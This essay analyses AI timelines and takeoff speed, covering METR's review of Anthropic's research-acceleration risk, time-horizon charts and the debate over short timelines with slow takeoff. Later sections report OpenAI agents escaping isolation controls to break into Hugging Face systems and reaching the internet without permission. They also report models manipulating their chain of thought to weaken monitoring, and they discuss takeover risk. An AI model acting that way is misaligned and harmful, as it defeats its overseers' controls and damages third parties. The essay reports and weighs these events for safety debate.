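None of these measurements can distinguish 1.97 from 2. The wording still matters because Anthropic's safety commitments depend on how much AI accelerates its research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Cotra, who now works at METR, read the company's policy and the November assessment together and thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

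McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including its position under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of more capable models. The analysis would be most useful if it included the evidence on causes and bottlenecks that Anthropic removed from METR's report.

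### Naam's case for much shorter tasks

In his November essay, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam challenges the use of time-horizon charts to predict when AI will take over research. He uses data from OpenAI and Google on real research work to argue that the tasks AI can usefully complete are far shorter than the charts imply, and that their length is growing more slowly than the charts imply.

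The OpenAI data in his September essay had already shown an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes on real research tasks, a small fraction of the benchmark figure. Benchmark tasks come with clear instructions and an automatic test of success, whereas a real research task may depend on an undocumented program or a colleague's half-explained idea, and may include judging whether the result is good.

AI could have nearly doubled the pace of research even if, as METR found, it can be trusted alone for only about 15 minutes, because it does not need to work alone for long to save people time.

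Suppose a researcher's work consists entirely of 15-minute tasks. She gives each one to an AI, spends three minutes checking the result, and does the task herself the one time in five that the AI fails. Her average time per task is 3 + 0.2 × 15 = 6 minutes, so she works 2.5 times as fast as before. If her work is half of the research process and the other half does not change, research as a whole goes about 1.4 times as fast, even though the AI is not reliable enough to work unsupervised for an afternoon.

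Even if the AI in this example never failed, spending three minutes on each check would limit her to working five times as fast, and the whole process would be less than 1.7 times as fast. For a much larger speedup, AI would have to handle longer stretches of work or become reliable enough that people could stop checking most of it. Naam's data concern this ability.

Much of the apparent conflict therefore comes from measuring different things. METR measured how much faster Anthropic's models are improving at well-defined tasks, mainly with people directing the research. Naam looked at how much real research AI at two other companies can complete unaided. A company's models can improve twice as fast while remaining poor at independent research, especially if they started out very poor at it.

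If METR is right about Anthropic and the improvement carries over to messy work, the length of real tasks that AI can complete should be rising quickly too. But Naam finds slow growth in OpenAI's data from June to October. The difference may arise because Anthropic is ahead of OpenAI in using AI for research, or because OpenAI's researchers are handing over harder tasks as the models improve. Naam favours the remaining explanation, that benchmark gains carry over only partly to real research. METR's own doubts about less clearly defined tasks are consistent with this.

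Anthropic could help settle the dispute by publishing how often its models complete real research tasks without help, using tasks of similar difficulty each month. Until then, METR's study is better evidence about the current pace, and Naam's data are better evidence about how soon companies could do without human researchers. Forecasts of a very fast takeoff depend more on how soon that happens, because AI labour can grow without limit only once people no longer have to direct and check it.

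### Who changed their forecasts

METR's own team was among those surprised by the result. Zvi notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15- to 1.3-fold in 2026, and says that the report moved many people towards shorter timelines. Zvi changed his own mind only slightly, because he already expected something like this. He argues that anyone whose views changed a lot should ask why they had not believed Anthropic and OpenAI. One reason to doubt the companies is that both profit when people believe their models are improving quickly, so confirmation from an outside organisation is stronger evidence than another company announcement.

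After Mythos Preview, Todd thought AI was making researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to accelerate progress much. He later extrapolated Anthropic's internal data on how much of its research Claude leads. If that trend continued, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, and research could be nearly fully automated by the end of that year.

This extrapolation assumes that the remaining tasks will be as easy to automate as the earlier ones. Companies tend to automate the easiest work first, and choosing which experiments are worth running may take longer to automate than writing the code for them. If Naam is right about unaided work, the trend should slow when companies reach tasks like choosing experiments.

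The AI Futures Project now forecasts a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), its term for AI that can take over all parts of AI research, in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. AI 2027 had placed the start of its intelligence explosion in the same year. Kokotajlo's median when the scenario came out was a year later.

Their condition about a slowdown matters because a forecaster could accept the AI Futures estimate and still think a SAR in 2027 unlikely if they expected companies or governments to slow AI development. In September 2026, while METR was still working inside his company, Amodei called on the industry to slow the pace at which it improves its models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, according to The Indian Express, but Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, opposed it.

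Zvi puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 below 50%, although he writes that a naive extrapolation would bring full recursive self-improvement in less than a year. The extrapolation assumes that present trends continue, and he lists several reasons they might not, including hidden bottlenecks, errors in the estimates and a decision to stop.

### Christiano's forecast and his own test

Christiano, whose 2018 essay made the best-known case that takeoff would be slow, now sees a reasonable chance that AI will be far beyond humans within a year. Under that essay's test, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

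Suppose AI far beyond humans arrives at the end of 2027, and world output grows at its usual 3% a year until then. If output doubles in 2028, takeoff is fast, because output will have grown by less than 13% over the previous four years instead of doubling. If the first one-year doubling begins in January 2029, output has to grow by 83% in 2028 for takeoff to count as slow. Growth of about 19% a year from 2028 through 2031 is enough only if the first one-year doubling doesn't begin until 2032.

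This scenario could still pass Christiano's test as worded, because vastly superhuman AI might need years to build factories, robots and power stations, and governments might restrict what it was allowed to do. But a pass would not support his argument for slow takeoff, because output would double after very powerful AI arrived. Christiano expected weaker systems to have transformed the economy before then. In this scenario, they would have left growth at 3%, and governments would face superhuman AI in a world much like today's.

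Christiano gave this a reasonable chance but did not predict that it will happen, and he could still consider a slow takeoff likely if AI takes longer to arrive. His forecast is also consistent with his earlier view, as Kokotajlo recalled it, that takeoff would probably be fast if AGI came within ten years.

The same scenario might count as slow by Davidson's measure. If AI could already do a fifth of cognitive work in late 2025 and can do all of it by late 2027, the takeoff would last two years and would now be half over.

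## Whether short timelines with slow takeoff are the safest combination

The length of takeoff matters largely because people expect a longer one to be safer. In February 2023, Altman wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was a slow takeoff that started soon. Hadshar and Lintz (2023) quote his reasons in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*. If AGI came soon, AI companies would find it easier to coordinate. Takeoff would also be slower because there would be less of a compute overhang, a stock of chips much larger than the best current methods use. A slower takeoff would give people more time to learn from experience how to make AI safe and how to adapt to it.

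Altman was describing his preference, which differed slightly from what OpenAI expected. In the same document, the company predicted that even a transition that started slowly would happen "pretty quickly in the final stages", and that AI companies would probably need to agree to slow down at critical moments. On this view, companies should move fast early so that they can slow down later.

Hadshar and Lintz did not work at OpenAI, and neither was fully convinced by the argument, but they tried to state it as strongly as they could. They argue that a slow, continuous takeoff is safer than a sudden one, that it is more likely if timelines are short, that time during takeoff is more valuable than time beforehand, and that people could get through such a takeoff safely. They concede that long timelines with an equally slow takeoff would be safer still. Short timelines are safer only if they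 slow takeoff enough to make up for the years lost before it.

### Whether a slow takeoff is safer

In a fast takeoff, governments have no time to work out a response, and a sudden jump could make AI too capable for the safeguards in place. Hadshar and Lintz also expect researchers to use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe, for example by using GPT-5 to align GPT-6. That should work better if the new model is only somewhat more capable, so small steps help even if they come quickly.

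But a slow takeoff leaves more time for competition. More companies and governments acquire powerful models, and each has a reason to deploy them before they are safe. Hadshar and Lintz reply that short timelines limit this spread, because today's few leading companies would probably still be ahead. Their reply gets weaker the longer takeoff lasts. A takeoff from 2028 to 2030 might involve only the current leaders, but one that runs until 2038 would give others ten years to catch up.

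### Compute overhang

Advanced AI needs both chips and methods for using them. If chips pile up faster than methods improve, a new method can suddenly put a huge stock of chips to work.

Suppose the stock of chips available for AI grows 2.5-fold a year, and researchers discover how to run a human-level AI researcher on 100 chips. If they discover this in 2028, when the world has 10 million chips for AI, they can run 100,000 AI researchers. If they discover it in 2032, the stock will be 2.5⁴ = 39 times larger, and they can run 3.9 million.

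| Year | AI researchers if the discovery comes in 2028 | If it comes in 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 100,000 | None |
| 2029 | 250,000 | None |
| 2030 | 625,000 | None |
| 2031 | 1.6 million | None |
| 2032 | 3.9 million | 3.9 million |

The AI workforce reaches the same size in 2032 on both paths. On the early path, people have four years to watch it grow and find out what goes wrong, while on the late path it arrives at full size. Hadshar and Lintz conclude from this kind of reasoning that a leading company might make the world safer by using up the available chips, even though this brings AGI closer.

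The early column assumes that the discovery doesn't change how fast companies buy chips, but it almost certainly would. If investors responded by expanding the stock of chips sixfold a year, there would be 3.6 million AI researchers by 2030. At tenfold a year, reaching 3.9 million would take about 19 months. An early start would still make takeoff more gradual, but by much less than the table suggests.

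In 2023 some readers of Altman's post thought short timelines would make a fast takeoff more likely. Companies were then spending far less on chips than they could afford, so if AGI arrived within a few years, they could still scale up quickly. Others took him to be comparing AGI now with AGI after ten more years of cheaper hardware, when a small cluster or even a laptop might run it. Scott Alexander makes the best case for this second reading in Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*. He argues that buying more computers is slow and visible. A company that has just spent $100 million on them will take a while to raise $1 billion, and people would probably notice a rogue AI ordering a giant computer, but a better algorithm could spread through existing computers without anyone noticing.

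A delay adds to the overhang only if chips accumulate while something else holds AI back, as might happen if governments banned large training runs but let chip factories expand. If everyone on Earth hibernated for 20 years and then resumed work, takeoff would be just as fast as without the delay. Governments could also restrict chips. One commenter on Hadshar and Lintz's post thought this would be easier than restricting software, because chipmaking depends on a fragile supply chain across several countries, and a few of those countries could slow everyone down.

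Critics used the same reasoning against Altman in early 2024, when he was seeking money, reportedly as much as $7 trillion, to build more chip factories. They said that anyone worried about a compute overhang should not be enlarging the stock of chips. If new factories raised the stock's annual growth from 2.5-fold to 3.5-fold, a method discovered four years later could run on 150 times as many chips, rather than 39 times as many.

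Altman's defenders answered that companies would use the new chips immediately, so developers would learn from them as they went. An AI hardware engineer added that chips designed for today's models might not be able to run a very different kind of AI. But the factories could switch to more flexible chips if those sold better, and a company that found a much more efficient method could run it on chips already in use. The critics' arguments are stronger. The overhang argument did not give Altman a good reason to want more chips, though he might have had good commercial reasons.

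Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, gives some reason to doubt that a large overhang would build up. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that important new algorithms tend to come from researchers with access to a lot of computing power. If he is right, algorithms would rarely fall far behind chips unless a law or a shortage of money held them back. Delay would then be less dangerous than Altman suggested, which would remove one of the main reasons for preferring short timelines.

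### Coordination, and how much companies can choose

Hadshar and Lintz also expect coordination to get harder over time. In 2023 only a handful of companies were building the most advanced AI, all of them Western, and most openly acknowledged the risks. AI also needed so much computing power that its developers could not easily hide. Over a longer period, more companies might catch up, staff might leave to found new ones, and Chinese developers might join the leaders.

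Alexander doubts that companies can secure the lead this argument relies on. OpenAI caught up with DeepMind, and within months of OpenAI's breakthroughs in language and image generation, several competitors had comparable systems. He thinks each attempt to get ahead moved everyone forward together. One participant in the 2023 discussions thought OpenAI's release of ChatGPT had made the race much worse.

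One commenter on Hadshar and Lintz's post raised a more basic objection: "You can't just choose 'slow takeoff'." The speed of takeoff depends mainly on the technology, while a company's clearest power is to make AGI arrive sooner. A company that does so could therefore end up with short timelines and a fast takeoff, a combination almost nobody wants.

Another participant still thought acceleration was a good bet and gave illustrative odds for two scenarios. If takeoff can be fast and alignment (making AI act as people intend) is hard, humanity has a 1% chance of survival without acceleration and no chance with it. If overhangs matter and alignment is merely tricky, acceleration raises the chance of survival from 5% to 50%. If the two scenarios are equally likely, the average chance is 25% with acceleration and 3% without.

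Almost all of that gain comes from the disputed jump from 5% to 50%. If acceleration instead lowered survival in the easier world from 50% to 40%, because researchers lost years they could have used, the average would be 20% with acceleration and 25.5% without. The calculation illustrates the bet but isn't an independent reason to take it.

### Time before takeoff and time during it

The third premise concerns how valuable a month during takeoff is compared with a month before it. Call this ratio v, and suppose a company gives up T months before takeoff to gain t months during it. The trade is worthwhile if v × t is greater than T. Giving up a year to gain six months requires v to be above 2, and giving up a year to gain one month requires v to be above 12.

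Hadshar and Lintz give several reasons why v might be large. Safety researchers could experiment on very powerful systems instead of guessing about them. Governments usually regulate in response to something, and then need time to draft and pass the rules. People also adapt to AI by using it. Alexander adds that nobody in the 1970s could have learned much about today's AI by studying industrial robot arms.

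A pause makes the opposite trade. One commenter guessed that algorithms and hardware contribute about equally to AI progress. If companies stopped work on algorithms for six months while hardware kept improving, they would save up three months of progress and release it when they resumed. The world would gain six months at today's level of AI and lose three at a more dangerous level. If v is 2, this pause would achieve nothing. Another commenter put v at 10, which would make losing the three later months equivalent to losing 30 months today.

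Participants apparently credited Christiano with a comment that later time is significantly more valuable. The commenter did not estimate v, but said that most safety work so far had been less than a tenth as valuable as work done close to a catastrophe would be. The commenter also thought faster AI progress had probably been harmful on balance since around GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Someone can therefore fully accept that later time is more valuable and still think OpenAI should have slowed down before Altman wrote his post, because the case for acceleration also depends on how much later time it adds.

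The safety researchers Alexander consulted gave a similar answer. They already had as much work as they could handle with existing models and wanted to understand them before the next generation arrived. One said the case for acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was hardly anything worth experimenting on.

Early years of safety research also make later ones more productive. A 2023 estimate put growth in the number of technical safety researchers at 28% a year. At that rate the number would multiply by 2.7 in four years, so a takeoff that began four years sooner would start with just over a third as many researchers. Some of that growth was a response to impressive AI, so slower progress might have attracted fewer people. But some research has to happen in sequence, with each result building on the last, so a larger field can't make up for all of the lost time.

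### Whether people could get through it safely

A path can be safer than every alternative and still be very dangerous, so Hadshar and Lintz also need their fourth premise, which they admit is the part they understand least. They hope that a test will reveal a dangerous ability, the leading companies will agree to slow down, and researchers will use the time to solve alignment or arrange a longer slowdown.

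AI would do much of the alignment research. This plan assumes that checking the research is easier than doing it, and that an AI can be useful for this research before it is dangerous. Today's models are safe enough to help build slightly better assistants, which help build the next ones, and so on. Language models may also be easier to align than the game-playing agents that many researchers once expected to lead to AGI, because they learn a lot about human values from text.

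One commenter doubted that testers could still tell how capable an AI is, or whether its research is sound, once it is smarter than they are. The natural reply is that people don't need to understand the whole system if slightly weaker AI can help them examine each step.

Pachocki gives the doubters some support from inside OpenAI. The company checks its models mainly by monitoring their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering. He says this is becoming less reliable, partly because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and partly because they can now do more without writing it down. He also warns that alignment may not advance fast enough to stay ahead of general ability. He thinks researchers may overcome the monitoring problems, and he wants AI to help them do it. But even though models improved in fairly small steps between 2023 and 2026,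 the tools for checking them started to become less reliable.

### Other rankings

Some safety researchers tentatively agreed with Altman in 2023 that this combination was the safest. One argued that an earlier boom kept Chinese companies from playing a larger part, left leadership with companies that took safety seriously, and made companies spend heavily on AI sooner, which left less unused potential to release at once. He would not have gone back in time to prevent the founding of OpenAI or DeepMind. But by 2023 he wanted AI progress to slow down, because he thought takeoff had already begun and models were good enough to experiment on.

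A commenter replied that long timelines with fast takeoff might be the safest combination. He thought most of the danger came from failing to solve the technical problem in time and from competitive pressure to deploy unsafe models. Long timelines give researchers more time to solve the technical problem, and a fast takeoff leaves less time for competitive pressure to build up. He accepted that a slow takeoff would let researchers learn by trial and error, but doubted that this would make up for the extra competition.

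Supporters of slow takeoff answered that warnings would persuade governments and companies of the danger, and so reduce the pressure to rush. They also pointed out that slowing the last stretch before dangerous AI is worth much more than slowing an earlier one. The China argument matters if the alternative is AGI in 30 years, but much less if it is AGI in ten, because American companies were several years ahead at the time.

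The disagreement is about how people will behave after a warning. A slow takeoff is much safer if they respond well, but if they keep competing, it mainly gives more of them dangerous AI. Alexander likewise wrote that every argument for "burning timeline" early works only if companies become far more careful later and governments respond sensibly to a crisis.

### What the Hugging Face incident taught

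The events of July 2026 were a fair test of this combination. During cybersecurity evaluations, OpenAI's agents got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called this a "warning shot" for the company and the world. OpenAI delayed training runs, built more isolated test environments, spent more computing power on monitoring and promised to pace its models' capabilities when its safeguards needed time to catch up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports that OpenAI paused training of GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, for just over two weeks.

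The incident changed behaviour, roughly as defenders of slow takeoff had predicted. AI was capable enough to alarm people but not to do irreversible harm. In a sudden takeoff, the first AI to escape its controls might have been far more powerful.

The weeks before the attack are less encouraging. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. By OpenAI's account, one of its teams saw agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand how serious this was. They fixed what they had found and let the evaluations resume. OpenAI had smaller warnings for more than a month but changed its plans only after a larger one.

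OpenAI had a better experience with a model that could work for very long periods. When staff used it, it misbehaved in ways that the company's tests had not caught. OpenAI withdrew access, built new tests and monitoring based on those failures, and then restored limited access. OpenAI wrote in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that this "reinforced the value of iterative deployment", the practice of releasing AI in stages and learning from each one. It published this on 20 July, the same day its investigators linked its own agents to the Hugging Face attack.

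Both lessons came from models that OpenAI was using internally. They support building AI in small steps and watching each step closely, but they are much weaker evidence for releasing every step to the public or moving through the steps quickly. Alexander argued in 2023 that a company that wanted gradual progress would release one model, then wait until society had adapted and researchers had learned what they could before releasing the next. OpenAI instead launched ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch a chatbot in February 2023 and planned to announce GPT-4 within months.

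### An extra year or two

Amodei called on the industry to slow down that September because of the incident and because AI had begun to help build its successors. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him calling current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He thought companies could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them "even an extra year or two" before models became critically capable, and they used that time to work on alignment.

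He had not signed the 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause. Models were then too weak, he said, to act coherently in the world or to deceive people and carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree. By 2026 he wanted more time because it had become much more valuable, which is an example of the third premise in practice.

Amodei also thought there might not be much time left. *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) quotes his worry that within six to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet", a network of hijacked computers. In 2023 Alexander had written that a frightening incident would be useful five years before dangerous superintelligence but perhaps useless five months before it. By Amodei's estimate, the gap between the July attack and a far more destructive one would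 be about eight to 14 months. The swarm he describes would fall short of superintelligence, so the comparison is inexact, but his gap is much closer to five months than to five years.

Rival companies supported Amodei's call, which fits the claim that a small group of leaders can coordinate. Governments were less willing. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese response was to dismiss the proposal as a "Cold War playbook". China had some grounds for suspicion, since Amodei also wanted to keep advanced chips from it so that it would not overtake the United States during a slowdown.

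At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to build more capable ones. He also asked Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every leading company. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter, objects that outsiders know both the original date and the new one only from Anthropic, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is finished. The company had already told investors about a delay of more than a month, which makes it more believable that the schedule changed, but makes the change less impressive as a response to Amodei's own appeal.

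These delays are short compared with an extra year or two. Six weeks is only about an eighth of a year. Even if each day of waiting delayed AI by a full day, it would take 90-day waits on four successive models, or 60-day waits on six, to gain one year. Forecasters who expect AI to take over AI research in 2027 think there may not be time for that many models.

Anthropic and OpenAI also agreed to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Zvi says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have let evaluators in but have not given them everything they promised, because they want to protect their trade secrets. Amodei still considers a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might reach powerful AI first. Zvi would like him to say whether he would want a pause that included everybody.

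One critic of Anthropic's approach put the chance of an AI takeover at perhaps 20% if the company had a three-month lead, and thought that two or three years used well would reduce that chance substantially. If that is roughly right, the companies have so far recovered only a small part of the time they would need under the 2023 argument.

### OpenAI's position since 2023

OpenAI still holds that gradual progress is safer. Its 2025 document *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company once imagined AGI as a single dramatic moment and now sees it as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. It argues that if progress is continuous, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, so deployment "aids rather than opposes safety".

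Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, thought this went too far. He complained that the statement nudges the company towards releasing a model unless somebody has incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* asks what "continuous" means and says the company's plan rests on unproven assumptions. The question is fair because continuous progress can still be extremely fast, and a company would then have little time to learn from one system before building the next.

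Neither the 2025 statement nor Pachocki's September 2026 essay repeats the claim that short timelines are safer. Pachocki's strongest argument for training smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against dangerous AI built by others. This differs from Altman's reason for speed and would apply even without a compute overhang.

Pachocki also says that greatly accelerating AI research is not the right choice for researchers as a group. He thinks no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer", and he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common. OpenAI still directs its research towards AI that improves itself, which he considers the only way to stay at the frontier. The company has not retracted Altman's ranking, but Pachocki, its chief scientist, now argues for a slower takeoff without arguing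 for shorter timelines.
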